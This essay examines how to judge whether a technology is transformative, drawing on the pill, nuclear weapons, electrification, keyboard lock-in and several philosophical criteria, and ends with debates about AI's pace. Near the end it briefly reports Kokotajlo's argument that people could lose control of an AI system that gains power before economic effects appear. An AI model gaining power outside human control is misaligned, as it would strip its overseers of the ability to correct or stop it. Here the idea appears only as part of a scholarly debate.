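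Deneault (2024), in *Power of the Pill?*, found that an apparent effect on college completion disappeared under newer statistical methods that allow a law's effect to vary between states and over time. She also found that trends in women's education already differed between states before abortion laws changed. This casts doubt on using those laws to study education and is some reason for caution about Myers's results too, although Myers studied marriage and births.

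All these comparisons measure the effect of getting legal access a few years earlier, not the effect of inventing the pill. Married women could already use it, and some single women got it by telling a doctor that they were engaged. The estimates would also miss any change in how all young women planned their lives, because researchers adjust for whatever women born in the same year have in common. IWPR's *The Economic Effects of Contraceptive Access* points out that merely knowing she will be able to control when she has children can affect a young woman's plans, even if she ends up having the same number. So the pill could have had a large effect even if studies find that early access had none.

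The usual charts would capture only a little of the pill's effect. A new lawyer's salary adds to national output, but the unpaid housework she stops doing isn't subtracted, and freedom from worry about pregnancy isn't counted because it has no market price. If Myers is right, the pill mainly affected sexual behaviour, which none of Muehlhauser's six measures covers.

### A war that did not happen

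National accounts add the cost of building nuclear weapons to output, and the weapons also raise Morris's score for war-making capacity. But their main effects are probably the wars they prevented and the risk of a far worse one, which these statistics don't measure.

The United States and the Soviet Union never fought each other in a full-scale war. Many people credit nuclear weapons, but the political scientist John Mueller argued in 1988 that memories of the Second World War and general satisfaction with the postwar order would have kept the peace without them. Comparing countries that have nuclear weapons with countries that don't doesn't help much to settle the question. States tend to build the weapons when they have dangerous enemies, so more wars among nuclear powers would not prove that the weapons cause war. Countries without them may be at peace because an ally has them. Deterrence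 is also incomplete, since India and Pakistan fought in Kashmir in 1999, a year after both had tested nuclear weapons.

The remaining risk is even harder to observe. If the chance of nuclear war is the same every year and independent of earlier years, then:

chance of at least one war = 1 − (1 − yearly chance)^years

If we assume a yearly chance of 0.5%, the chance over 80 years is 1 − 0.995^80, or about 33%. The table shows how much this result depends on the assumed yearly chance.

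| Assumed yearly chance | At least one war in 80 years | No war in 80 years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 8% | 92% |
| 0.5% | 33% | 67% |
| 1% | 55% | 45% |
| 2% | 80% | 20% |

Imagine two worlds that both go 80 years without a nuclear war. In one, the risk of war was zero. In the other, it was 0.5% a year, or about one in three over the whole period. Their records of income, population and life expectancy could be identical, because those records contain only what happened.

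Eighty years of peace should still make us somewhat more optimistic, because it is about twice as likely if the yearly chance of war is 0.1% as it would be at 1%. But it can't rule out high risks. Even at 3.7% a year, there would be about a one-in-twenty chance of getting through 80 years without a war.

Researchers can also study near misses or ask experts for probabilities. John F. Kennedy reportedly put the chance of war during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 at between one in three and one in two. At a risk of 0.5% a year, it would take about 80 years for the total risk to reach his lower figure. He knew more about American decisions than almost anyone, but one peaceful outcome isn't enough to check an estimate like this.

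Even whether nuclear weapons save lives on balance depends on guesses. Suppose they create a 0.5% yearly chance of a war that kills 30% of humanity, an average loss of 0.15% of the population a year. Suppose also that without them there would be a 2% yearly chance of a conventional world war that kills 3%, about the share killed in the Second World War. The average loss without them would be 0.06% a year, so they would cause more deaths than they prevent. If the yearly chance of the conventional war were 6%, that loss would be 0.18%, and nuclear weapons would save lives on balance.

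### Putting different effects on one scale

Comparing such effects with economic growth requires a common unit, and economists have mostly tried money. In 2019 Erik Brynjolfsson, Avinash Collis and Felix Eggers published experiments that put a price on free digital goods. They asked people how much they would have to be paid to give up Facebook for a month. They made the offer real for a few randomly chosen participants, who got the money only if they stayed off the site. The median answer in 2016 was about $48. Users paid nothing for Facebook, so output statistics included only its income from advertising and similar sources.

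They also ran larger surveys with hypothetical choices. The median American would have needed about $17,500 a year to give up all search engines, $8,400 for email and $3,600 for online maps. These amounts shouldn't be added together, although their sum is almost $30,000, or about half of American output per person at the time, because each answer assumes that the person keeps the other two. Someone who could email a friend for answers if they lost search engines might need more than the sum of the two amounts to give up both, while someone who uses email mostly to send links might need less.

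These prices also depend on what everyone else does. A student may want $48 to leave Facebook because all her friends are on it. If they all left together, she might want much less, or even prefer that everyone leave. The method therefore measures what a product is worth to one person in a society already organised around it, which may be very different from what the society gained when the product arrived. It also can't value printing in 1550, because nobody can offer people who lived then money to give up their books.

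William Nordhaus put a monetary value on longer life in *The Health of Nations* (2002). Economists usually derive such a value from the extra pay that workers get for dangerous jobs. Suppose each worker wants an extra $700 a year to accept an additional 1 in 10,000 risk of death. Ten thousand workers would together receive $7 million for one expected death, and economists call this total the value of a statistical life. Multiplying it by the fall in death rates gives an estimate of what better survival is worth. Nordhaus concluded that the longer lives Americans gained during the twentieth century were worth about as much as all the growth in their other consumption, so a chart of output per person would leave out roughly half of the improvement.

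His result measures the gain from all causes, so it doesn't separate the contributions of antibiotics, clean water and better food. Richer people also demand more money to take risks, so this method gives a lower value to the same year of life in a poor country or an earlier century. That is a serious problem for comparisons with a time when nearly everyone was poor.

The nuclear war assumed above gives each person a yearly risk of death of 15 in 10,000. At $700 for each 1 in 10,000, that is a cost of $10,500 per person per year, before subtracting any benefit from wars avoided. This figure depends on the assumed chance of war, and halving that chance would halve the cost. Extrapolating from small risks is also doubtful, because someone who accepts $700 for a tiny risk would not accept $7 million to be killed, and workers' wages don't measure the value of a whole civilisation's survival.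 The method misses most of the pill's effects, which were not on how long people lived.

In *The pursuit of well-being*, McCants (2025) thinks that measures of material wealth alone are narrow and often misleading. She wants measures that also cover lifespan, mental capabilities, security, a say in government and social life. On security, she cites the philosopher Jeremy Bentham, who argued that beyond a certain point the fear of losing what we have stops us enjoying it. If he was right, nuclear weapons may already have reduced well-being through fear, even if a nuclear war never happens.

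Scoring each area of life separately, as Muehlhauser did, can include such effects without deciding how many dollars a vote is worth. But separate scores often can't rank two technologies unless we choose how to weight them. Suppose one technology raises health by 30 points and leaves freedom unchanged, while another raises health by 10 and freedom by 15. With equal weights, the first has the higher average gain, 15 to 12.5. If freedom counts twice as much as health, the second does, 13.3 to 10. A score can also count harm as progress. For example, a new bomb that made everyone less safe would raise Muehlhauser's measure of war-making capacity.

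### Do long records bias the comparison?

Muehlhauser admits that his choice of measures was "heavily constrained by the limited availability of long-run data". Besides happiness and social life, he considered but left out vitality (whether people feel healthy and energetic) because nobody had measured it until fairly recently. He also lacked long-run estimates of economic mobility and inequality within countries or cities. One advantage of war-making capacity as a measure was that historians and armies had recorded wars obsessively. McCants adds that evidence for some aspects of past well-being may not exist at all.

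So the selection favours technologies that affect what people have recorded for centuries. The pill is at a disadvantage because many of its likely effects were on relationships, sexual behaviour and young women's expectations, and researchers rarely asked single women about contraception even in the 1960s. A major American fertility survey in 1970 excluded unmarried women.

However, Muehlhauser's chart leaves out some things that have long records. A British Library catalogue lists almost 28,000 books printed before 1501, which makes early printing one of the better documented industries of its time, but the number of books is not among his six measures. English parish registers record marriages from the sixteenth century onwards, but he does not use age at marriage either. People choose measures partly by what they think matters, and more data would not remove that choice.

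A longer series would not always be more informative either. Women in seventeenth-century England first married at about 26 on average, later than most American women did in 1960. On a chart covering four centuries, the delay that Goldin and Katz studied would look like a return to an old pattern. The chart would not show that many seventeenth-century couples waited because they could not yet afford a household, or that few had a reliable way to have sex without risking pregnancy in the meantime.

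Some measures miss women's experience even where the records are good. Polity IV, the dataset behind Muehlhauser's democracy curve, gives Switzerland its top democracy score from 1848, so the curve does not reflect Swiss women gaining the vote in national elections in 1971.

The missing measures might have risen even more steeply during the Industrial Revolution than the ones Muehlhauser charted, or they might have stayed flat, so their absence doesn't prove that the Industrial Revolution was smaller than it looks. The bias is a bigger problem for claims about other technologies. When printing or the pill doesn't visibly change the trend in income, we can conclude that it had no large effect on income, but we still know very little about how its total effect compares with that of industry.

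## Which criteria other than size have been proposed?

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone build their definition around irreversibility. They call a change transformative only if it is practically irreversible, meaning that no group could undo it, even with the will, knowledge and resources to try. Nobody knows how the total effects of the pill and the steam engine compare, but it may be easier to say whether people could go back to living without either.

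### Changes that nobody can undo

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone follow an earlier account in which an irreversible change has long-lasting effects, is impossible or extremely costly to revoke, and creates, destroys or damages something with no functional equivalent. They add "practically" to "irreversible" because it is very hard to be sure that nobody could ever reverse a change.

People can come to depend on a technology so much that they cannot give it up. Eliminating electricity today would very likely cause a catastrophic loss of life by disrupting health care and international trade. A technology can also permanently change incentives. Few people depend on nuclear weapons for their daily needs, but great powers can no longer plan a war against each other as they did before 1945.

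Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone think nuclear weapons have changed warfare permanently, because countries that dismantle them still know how to build more. South Africa has dismantled its weapons, and other countries could in principle do the same. But people rarely forget how to make any published invention, so almost every invention would pass a test that required only lasting knowledge. To be useful, the test has to concern what an invention did to society.

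They then sort irreversible changes by breadth, which is how many areas of life a change reaches, and extremity, which is how large it is relative to its period. This gives three levels:

| Level | The change must be | Historical analogue |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Narrowly transformative | Practically irreversible, mainly in one domain such as warfare or education | The effect of nuclear weapons on warfare |
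| Transformative | Practically irreversible, and broad enough to affect most important aspects of life | Electricity, the internal combustion engine |
| Radically transformative | Also extreme enough to radically change measures of progress and well-being, or to reverse trends that people had thought irreversible | The agricultural and industrial revolutions |

The levels are defined for AI, and a system qualifies if it has the potential to cause the change, even if it hasn't done so. Only the top level corresponds to Karnofsky's definition, so AI with as much impact as electricity would count as transformative under the levels but not under his definition.

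Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone say in a footnote that breadth and extremity often go together, and that for practical reasons they concentrate on cases where both increase at once. Nuclear weapons don't fit this pattern well, because they also suggest that such weapons had an extreme effect on a narrow part of life. Their scheme has no separate level for changes that are extreme but narrow, so a new kind of school that permanently changed education, but only slightly, would be at the same bottom level as nuclear weapons.

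Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone also admit that no single technology matches the top level. Historians disagree about how much steam power, the obvious candidate, mattered to the Industrial Revolution, and Crafts's estimates show it adding almost nothing to British growth before 1830. Radical transformations seem to have come from clusters of technologies, perhaps interacting with other social changes. They reply that AI may itself be a cluster, since it includes language processing, computer vision and robot learning. That is reasonable, but electricity should then be treated the same way, since it brought the motor, the telephone and the electric light.

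### A permanent keyboard

The QWERTY keyboard shows that a change can be nearly permanent without being large. The layout dates from an 1878 typewriter patent and is still the most widely used, although many people think its arrangement is poor. Typists learn it because most keyboards have it, and manufacturers keep making it because typists have learned it, which economists call lock-in. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone describe the layout as benign "but perhaps still important", though it would not show up in any of Muehlhauser's six measures.

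Strictly speaking, the keyboard may fail the test, because another arrangement of keys would do the same job and so counts as a functional equivalent. But other trivial changes would still pass, such as a new factory wiping out an obscure species of beetle. Nobody can bring the species back and nothing quite replaces it, but its loss changes hardly anyone's life.

The irreversibility test can also exclude changes that matter a great deal. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone leave out racial and gender bias in AI systems because past progress against such bias suggests that people can reverse it. Democracy might also fail the test, because many countries have gained it and then lost it, even though its spread greatly increased political freedom. Irreversibility can therefore only be a requirement in addition to size, and judging size by breadth and extremity brings back all the problems of choosing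 what to measure.

### Hopster's seven criteria

The philosopher Jeroen Hopster (2021), in *What are socially disruptive technologies?*, is more interested in upheaval than in permanence. He proposed seven criteria for how disruptive a technology is:

| Criterion | A technology is more disruptive if | Hopster's examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Depth | It challenges deeply held beliefs, norms or ideas about human abilities | AI, but not the floppy disk |
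| Range | It affects many areas of life | Blockchain, but not exoskeletons for soldiers |
| Valence | People feel strongly that its effects are good or bad | Artificial wombs, but not better batteries |
| Ethical salience | It raises serious moral problems | Genome editing, but not coffee capsules |
| Uncertainty | People can't foresee its effects or agree how to respond | – |
| Pace | Change comes quickly | – |
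| Reversibility | Its effects are hard to undo | Reflecting sunlight to cool the planet |

A technology doesn't need to meet all seven criteria. Hopster considers depth a core criterion and reversibility arguably a subsidiary one, which is almost the opposite of Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's priorities. He doesn't specify how much weight the others should get, and he expects that more criteria may be needed. Some of the seven also overlap. Hopster notes that irreversible effects usually raise more serious ethical questions, so irreversibility can raise a technology's score twice.

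Hopster separates disruption from causal influence, using wastewater treatment as an example. Modern life would be radically different without it, but today it mostly helps people carry on as they are, so he calls it a socially sustaining technology. Such a technology could be worth a large share of national income by Fogel's method, yet hardly count as disruptive by Hopster's criterion.

How disruptive a technology is also depends on the date, because a technology that upset one way of life may later sustain another. Hopster counts electric lighting among the historically disruptive technologies, along with the printing press and the internet, but a city that installed electric lights one year would disrupt very little by continuing to use them the next.

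Farming fits these criteria poorly. Its effects were deep, wide-ranging and hard to reverse, but they took thousands of years, so it would score very low on pace. Hopster accepts that a transformation can be slow, and describes disruption as the period when a new way of life hasn't yet settled. His criteria therefore identify technologies that are hard to live through, which may not be the ones that eventually change society most.

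### Technologies that change moral beliefs

Depth covers effects that statistics on output and population don't measure. Before mechanical ventilators, someone whose brain stopped working soon stopped breathing, so doctors rarely had to ask which event was death. Ventilators can keep a person breathing after the brain has stopped working, and Hopster uses them as an example of a technology that challenged the distinction between dead and alive. That distinction affects when doctors may switch off a machine or remove an organ.

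In *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a book on disruptive technologies, Van de Poel, Hopster and colleagues call this conceptual disruption. Their example is a robot that looks and acts human, which people might classify as either a person or a machine. A later chapter, *Conceptual Disruption and the Ethics of Technology*, uses "social disruption" more broadly, for changes that prevent important parts of society from continuing as before and leave people disoriented about norms.

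The pill may have changed moral beliefs by weakening one of the reasons for them. One argument against sex before marriage was the risk of having a child the parents couldn't support. Reliable contraception greatly reduces that risk, though it doesn't address religious objections. If Myers is right that the pill fuelled the sexual revolution, its largest effect may have been this change in moral beliefs.

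The pill's effect is as hard to separate from other causes as the effect of railroads was. Hopster distinguishes moral disruptions, which can happen without anyone intending them, from moral revolutions, which activists bring about deliberately. Both were probably happening in the 1960s and 1970s, when feminists were campaigning for changes that the pill also made easier. A survey could show that people had become more tolerant of sex before marriage, but not how tolerant they would have been without the pill.

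In *Defining socially disruptive technologies and reframing the ethical challenges they pose*, Anderson, Hopster and Lundgren (2026) argue that disruptive technologies such as birth control change norms, which makes it harder for people to know how to behave and to coordinate with each other. They consider this bad in a narrow sense, although the result may be significant moral progress.

*Rethinking Disruptive Technologies* (2026) argues that people need skills and resources to adapt to disruptive technologies, and that those who have fewer of them suffer more of the harm. A possible example is the women who, in Goldin and Katz's theory of the pill, may have been hurt by later marriage.

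### What would have happened anyway

None of these criteria gives a way to subtract what would have happened without the technology. MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder (2022) offer one in *The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework*. They consider a feature of the world and an event that affects how long it lasts. The feature could be an institution or, in one of their examples, the prevalence of QWERTY keyboards.

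Let V be the total value the feature contributes and T the time it lasts, given that the event happens. ΔV and ΔT are the differences the event makes to V and T. The three factors are then:

significance = ΔV / ΔT

persistence = T

contingency = ΔT / T

Persistence is how long the feature lasts in total, and contingency is the share of that time that depends on the event. Significance is the feature's average value per year during that extra time. Jakob's forum post *Visualizations of the significance* (2022) illustrates significance and persistence with public spending in Oslo. Flu vaccines and snow sculptures both last for one winter, but the vaccines have greater significance because they matter more. Stone sculptures would have greater persistence than snow ones.

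Multiplying the three factors gives the value added over the counterfactual, because ΔT and T both cancel:

(ΔV / ΔT) × T × (ΔT / T) = ΔV

MacAskill and colleagues give an example in which a feature would be worth 1, 2, 4 and 8 in four successive periods. The feature exists in all four periods if the event happens but only in the middle two if it doesn't, so the event adds 1 + 8 = 9. Significance is 9/2, persistence is 4 and contingency is 1/2, and their product is also 9.

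The formula can rank a small change above a much larger one. Suppose an inventor produces a machine worth 100 units a year, but someone else would have invented it ten years later. Another inventor produces a machine worth only 5 units a year that nobody else would ever have thought of. Both remain in use until the same date, 1,000 years from now:

larger change: 100 × 1,000 × 0.01 = 1,000

smaller change: 5 × 1,000 × 1 = 5,000

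The less valuable machine scores five times higher, but the scores measure what each inventor achieved by acting when they did. If we ask what the world would lose if nobody ever had the more valuable machine, its contingency is 1 and its value is 100,000. Debates about transformative technology are usually about the machine, so a low score for its inventor doesn't make the technology unimportant. The distinction matters to someone deciding whether to speed up an invention that would be made eventually anyway.

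The formula works best when an event mainly makes something last longer. If an event improves a feature without changing how long it lasts, ΔT is zero, and calculating significance would mean dividing by zero. For such cases, MacAskill and colleagues sketch another version, in which significance is V/T and contingency is ΔV/V. In their example, these are 15/4 and 9/15, and multiplying them together and then by the persistence of 4 again gives 9. But this kind of contingency is harder to estimate.

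They also warn against multiplying the averages of the factors when the future is uncertain. Suppose a fully contingent change is equally likely to be worth 10 units a year for 1,000 years or 2 units a year for 10 years. Its expected value is the average of 10,000 and 20, or 5,010. Multiplying the average yearly value, 6, by the average duration, 505 years, gives only 3,030. This result is much too low because the outcome worth more per year also lasts longer.

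### Importance compared with what?

MacAskill and colleagues measure how much value an event adds. The philosopher Guy Kahane argues in *Importance, Value, and Causal Impact* that something is important within a domain to the extent that it changes the domain's overall value compared with other things in it, so its importance also depends on what else the domain contains. On this view, the playwright Ben Jonson would have been a more important Elizabethan if Shakespeare had died young, even if Jonson had written the same plays and influenced the same people.

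Kahane denies that a large causal impact is enough to make humanity important. He imagines a device that can shift the orbits of lifeless planets in distant galaxies. Its physical effects would be enormous, but they would make nothing better or worse, so the device would not make humanity important.

Kahane also denies that causal impact is necessary for importance. Franz Kafka asked his friend Max Brod to destroy his manuscripts. If Brod had obeyed, Kafka would have influenced few people, but Kahane thinks he would still have been an extraordinarily important writer because he would have written great works. Kahane therefore rejects a compromise, which he attributes to the philosophers Robert Nozick and David Benatar, that something is important only if it affects value by having a large causal impact.

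This dispute matters less for technologies than for novels, since a great novel may be valuable in itself even if nobody reads it. Kahane says that important things typically gain their importance through their effects, and technologies nearly always do. More usefully here, he also says that a claim of importance must specify a domain. The contraceptive pill could be one of the most important inventions in the history of family life but a minor one in the history of energy.

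*On Keeping Things in Proportion* (2019) explores a related view, Proportionalism, on which a thing's importance depends on its share of the world's total value. Something worth 10 units would have a 10% share in a world worth 100 units, but only 1% in a world worth 1,000. On such a view, electricity could become less important because later inventions were even better, although the good it had done was unchanged. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone avoid this by judging a change relative to its own period.

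### Four technologies compared

The table applies each scheme to electricity, nuclear weapons, the contraceptive pill and the keyboard layout. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone classify the first two themselves. Hopster discusses electric lighting and nuclear technology, and *Rethinking Disruptive Technologies* lists birth control among the standard examples of disruption. The remaining entries are rough applications of the definitions.

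| Technology | Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone | Hopster | MacAskill and colleagues | Kahane, for world history |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Electricity | Transformative | High, mainly for its range | High significance and persistence, low contingency for any one inventor | Very important |
| Nuclear weapons | Narrowly transformative | High, despite a narrower range | Long persistence, but significance could be positive or negative | Very important, unless harms and benefits cancel |
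| The pill | Narrowly transformative, if the change in norms is permanent | High, mainly for depth and ethical salience | Contingency limited by other contraceptives and abortion | Less important than electricity, but important for family life |
| Keyboard layout | Locked in, but too minor to classify easily | Low except for reversibility | High contingency and persistence, tiny significance | Unimportant |

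Hopster's criteria could rank either electricity or the contraceptive pill higher, depending on how they are weighted. Electricity reached more areas of life, but the pill raised harder moral questions and spread faster. Giving most weight to depth might put the pill ahead, while giving most weight to range would favour electricity.

The criteria disagree most sharply about nuclear weapons. Suppose the chance of a conventional world war without them were 5% a year. With the death tolls and nuclear risk assumed earlier, the weapons would then prevent as many deaths on average as they cause. If only deaths count, the change in overall value (ΔV) would be zero, so the weapons would be unimportant by Kahane's criterion. Hopster's criteria would still reflect the large difference between a world with frequent conventional wars and one with a small risk of nuclear war.

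The keyboard's low rank is less certain than it looks. If another layout saved a billion people one minute a day, the total would be about 6 billion hours a year, roughly the working time of 3 million full-time employees. Over a century the saving would be considerable, even if no typist noticed much. However, in 1990 the economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis disputed the evidence that rival layouts are much faster, so the real saving might be close to zero.

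### Can a scheme avoid value judgements?

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's scheme seems the most factual, since whether people can undo a change doesn't depend on whether they should. But its middle level requires effects on "most important aspects of life and society", so someone has to decide which aspects are important and how to divide life into domains. The pill's effect looks narrow if sex, marriage and careers count as one domain, but much broader if they count as three.

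Applying Hopster's criteria partly involves describing people's values without judging them. A sociologist could record how strongly people reacted to the contraceptive pill without deciding whether they were right. The results would depend on whom she asked, since a bishop and a student might have reacted very differently in 1965. The criterion of ethical salience also requires a judgement that an issue is morally significant and not merely upsetting.

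The schemes proposed by MacAskill and colleagues and by Kahane require value judgements from the start, because they measure differences in value. A feminist and a religious opponent of contraception could agree on every fact about the pill, and even that it was very important, but disagree about whether it was good or bad. They would also rank its importance differently if one of them thought sexual freedom mattered little either way.

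Used alone, practical irreversibility comes closest to avoiding such judgements. But the loss of a beetle and the loss of a civilisation can both be irreversible, and anyone who wants the second to count for more has to say what makes it worse.

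## Can the test be applied before the change has happened?

People mostly call a technology transformative to decide what to do about it before its effects arrive. A foundation wants to know which research to fund, and a government which machines to regulate. But a test based on effects can't be applied until the effects exist, which is too late for many of these decisions. To avoid this problem, some writers on AI call a technology transformative if it has the potential to cause a large enough change, while others count a change once it has become inevitable, even if it is still decades away.

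### Potential effects

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's three levels depend on a technology's potential, and Karnofsky later moved towards that approach too. In 2021, he described transformative AI on his blog Cold Takes as "powerful enough to bring us into a new, qualitatively different future". Under that description, a system could qualify before anybody used it.

Claims about a technology's potential are hard to refute. If the predicted change doesn't happen, the technology's defenders can blame its price, the law or cautious customers. If "potential" allows for centuries of improvement and a supply of cheap coal, even Heron's steam engine had the potential to transform the ancient world.

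A claim about a change that hasn't happened yet becomes testable when it states its conditions. Cotra's claim, for example, assumes that people use the software everywhere it would be profitable. Suppose an engineer claims that a machine will double a factory's output within five years if the owner rebuilds the factory around it. If ten owners rebuild and output rises by only 10% in that time, the claim is false. If they just install the machine in their old buildings, we learn much less about whether the claim is true.

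### Effects that nobody can stop

In a footnote, Muehlhauser explains that Open Philanthropy saw a decent chance that an impact on the scale of the Industrial Revolution would be more or less "locked" in by 2036, though it did not necessarily expect the impact to be visible by then. Being locked in this way is different from practical irreversibility, which concerns changes that have already happened.

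If people stopped a change, that shows it was not locked in. In the 1950s, enthusiasts for nuclear power hoped for electricity too cheap to meter. Nuclear power's share of the world's electricity reached about 17% in the 1990s and has since fallen to about 9%. It was therefore not certain in 1960 that nuclear power would replace coal.

It is much harder to confirm that a change was locked in. If AI transforms the world in 2060, the change may have been inevitable by 2036, or it may have depended on a law passed in 2045. If nothing has happened by 2060, a believer can say that the change is still coming. The claim needs a deadline and a list of things people could do that would not prevent the change.

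### The 2036 forecast

Karnofsky made his forecast in May 2016, so its twenty-year period ends in May 2036. He considered his figure of at least 10% moderately robust, and he was highly confident that a thorough investigation would give at least 1%. In the survey of AI researchers he found most useful, the median year for a 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence was 2024, and the mean was 2034. He put little weight on these answers because he believed most respondents had given them without much thought.

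Karnofsky relied more on long conversations with three young AI researchers who were also his friends, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt. They tried to list the kinds of reasoning that machines still could not do. It was not clear that the list was long, or that any of the problems required decades of trial and error. He said that a longer and more varied list would have lowered his 2016 estimate, as would more pessimistic advisers.

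Waiting until 2036 is a poor test of Karnofsky's estimate that transformative AI has a 10% chance of arriving by then. Suppose a sceptic puts the chance at 1%. If transformative AI arrives in time, Karnofsky will have given that outcome ten times the probability the sceptic did. If it doesn't, the sceptic will have given that outcome a 99% chance and Karnofsky 90%, a ratio of only 1.1, so the failure to arrive would be only weak evidence against his estimate.

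We could learn more by scoring many of his forecasts together. In the same post he put the chance at 5% or less that meat grown from stem cells would compete with ordinary meat within twenty years, and said the same of a highly effective drug against a broad range of cancers. But three forecasts are far too few to show whether events that a forecaster gives a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time.

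People could also disagree about whether the event has happened. Karnofsky based the forecast on his detailed definition, but Muehlhauser's footnote concerns effects that are locked in, and Karnofsky's later post on the burden of proof ties the 2036 date to a capability. The table applies these three readings to imaginary states of the world in May 2036.

| State of the world | Effects realised | Detailed definition | Effects locked in |
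| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Machines can do most of the jobs of 2016 at the cost of human labour, but few employers use them | No | Yes | Disputable |
| AI writes nearly all software, and other work has hardly changed | No | Probably not | Disputable |
| AI has invented a cheap source of energy without human help, and nobody has built it yet | No | Only if people later credit it with a transition | Disputable |
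| World output has grown by 20% a year for five years, mainly because of AI | Probably, if growth lasts | Probably | Probably |

The clause about jobs and wages would be the easiest to settle. A panel could draw a sample of jobs from 2016, weight them by wages, and check whether machines do the work at a similar cost. The panel would still have to decide whether a machine that keeps a nurse's records but cannot lift a patient does most of her job. Even if the panel found that the clause was clearly met, that would not show that anything like an industrial revolution must follow.

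### Why electric motors took forty years

Paul David's work on electricity is the best-known account of how long such effects can take. Around 1900, steam engines supplied about 80% of the power that drove machinery in American factories. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes how the engine turned metal shafts that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of the floor. Belts carried power to the machines, so the machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. All the shafts turned all day, even when few machines were running, and one breakdown could stop the whole factory.

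Manufacturers probably first used electric motors to drive machinery in 1883. Many put a motor where the steam engine had been and kept the shafts and belts. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, one motor drove 1,200 looms this way. A large factory often saved nothing by switching, because big steam engines were fairly efficient and electricity was expensive.

The figures below come from Devine, from David's *Understanding Digital Technology’s Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (2000), and from David and Wright's *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges* (2003).

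| Year | Electric motors' share of the power driving US factory machinery |
| --- | --- |
| 1889 | Under 0.5% |
| 1899 | About 5% |
| 1904 | About 11% |
| 1919 | Just over 50% |
| 1929 | Nearly 80% |

The large gains came when manufacturers gave each machine its own motor (unit drive). They could then remove the overhead shafts, build lighter, single-storey factories, and arrange the machines in the order materials passed through them. They could also change one department without shutting down the rest. But this usually required a new factory, and few owners wanted to scrap an old one that still worked. Cheap electricity from regional power stations came only after about 1914, and depended partly on political changes that freed power companies from regulation by individual towns.

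According to David and Wright, total factor productivity in American manufacturing grew by 0.2% a year between 1909 and 1919 and by 5.3% a year over the next decade. The growth rate rose in 13 of 14 groups of industries, which suggests a common cause. Electricity is one candidate, and more expensive labour is another. Mass immigration from Europe had ended, and industrial wages, adjusted for prices, were 50% to 70% higher after 1920 than a decade before. Employers therefore had a strong reason to reorganise work just as fitting each machine with its own electric motor made that easier.

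Other countries provide a rough check on whether these effects were bound to happen. Factories in Britain and Japan also switched to electricity, under quite different institutions, so the switch was probably hard to prevent. The gains varied much more, with manufacturing productivity growing 4.3% a year in Japan in the 1920s but only 1.9% a year in Britain between 1924 and 1937. An engineer in 1900 could have predicted fairly safely that factories would switch to electricity, but had no good way to predict how much this would raise productivity.

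### Computers and the productivity statistics

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." American firms had been buying computers for years, yet productivity had grown much more slowly since the early 1970s than in the two decades before. Economists came to call this the productivity paradox.

David (1990) replied that an observer in 1900 could have made the same remark about dynamos, the generators that supplied electric power. Only 3% of American homes had electric light in 1899. Dale Jorgenson and Kevin Stiroh estimated that computers provided 0.56% of the services of American business equipment in 1979 and 13.8% in 1990. Using these estimates in a later paper, David concluded that computers had spread about as far through the economy by the late 1980s as electricity had through American factories at the start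 of the twentieth century.

He also showed that a cost-cutting technology has its largest effect on productivity growth after more than half of firms have adopted it. If adoption follows the usual S-shaped curve, firms switch fastest around the halfway point. Costs have also fallen by then, so each further saving is a larger share of the remaining cost.

American productivity growth did pick up in the late 1990s. David had been cautiously optimistic, but he warned against reading the history of the dynamo as a timetable. He thought it showed that 1990 was too early to be disappointed with computers, but denied that it meant a surge had to come. In its first decades, a technology with delayed effects looks much like one that will never have any, so people can cite delay to defend either. Evidence from the few places that have already reorganised is more useful than the national average, because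 it shows what the technology does once the obstacle has gone.

### Did economists notice the Industrial Revolution?

Economists who lived through the Industrial Revolution noticed the machines but mostly did not expect lasting growth. Adam Smith published *The Wealth of Nations* in 1776, the year James Watt's first commercial engines began work, but his famous example of productivity is a pin workshop, where the gains come mainly from dividing the work among several people. Thomas Malthus and David Ricardo expected the limited supply of good land to hold back living standards. Ricardo added a chapter on machinery to his *Principles* in 1821, but his main concern there was that it could harm workers.

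In 1832 the mathematician Charles Babbage published a book about machines and factories. Yet in 1848 John Stuart Mill still doubted that the mechanical inventions made so far had lightened anyone's daily work. The term "industrial revolution" became common in English only after 1884, when Arnold Toynbee's lectures on the subject appeared in print.

Mill may have read the evidence correctly. Research by Robert Allen, cited in Kishtainy's *A New Industrial Revolution?* (2025), found that British wages stagnated while output per worker rose, and caught up only after the middle of the nineteenth century.

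### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) apply the lesson about delay to AI in *AI as Normal Technology*. They use "normal" to describe current AI, to predict its foreseeable future and to recommend how people should treat it. They count electricity and the internet as normal too, so the word doesn't mean that AI's effects will be small. They reject the view of AI as something like a separate species that might escape human control.

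Narayanan and Kapoor separate stages that people often confuse. In slides for a talk on the essay, Narayanan distinguishes the invention of a method, such as large language models, from the products that firms build with it, such as a code editor. People then have to adopt the products and adapt their work to them. A test of a model measures progress at the first stage and doesn't show whether any product is useful. In medicine and other fields where mistakes can do serious harm, he and Kapoor expect adoption to lag decades behind what the technology can do, because institutions and regulators change slowly.

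If they are right, AI could satisfy Karnofsky's clause about jobs long before it changed society much. They could still accept that the eventual change will be very large. Their disagreement with people who expect a sudden transformation is mainly about speed and control.

In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the critic oliviahelens grants that AI's effects may be gradual at first but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies. The objection is logically sound, because a slow start is compatible with almost any later path. Kokotajlo's point is more damaging. He argues that people may lose control of AI before economic growth rises, and slow adoption by hospitals would offer little protection against a system that gained power in some other way.

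The Foundation for American Innovation's *Empiricists vs Extrapolators* criticises people who wait for effects before they act. It compares the release of ChatGPT in 2022 to the sea drawing back before a tsunami. But people know what a receding sea means from the records of many tsunamis, and there are no comparable records of what follows the release of a chatbot. *AI as Social Technology* (Farrell and Shalizi, 2026) is closer to Narayanan and Kapoor's view. It mocks forecasts in which AI dissolves human institutions like an alchemist's solvent and leaves pure progress.
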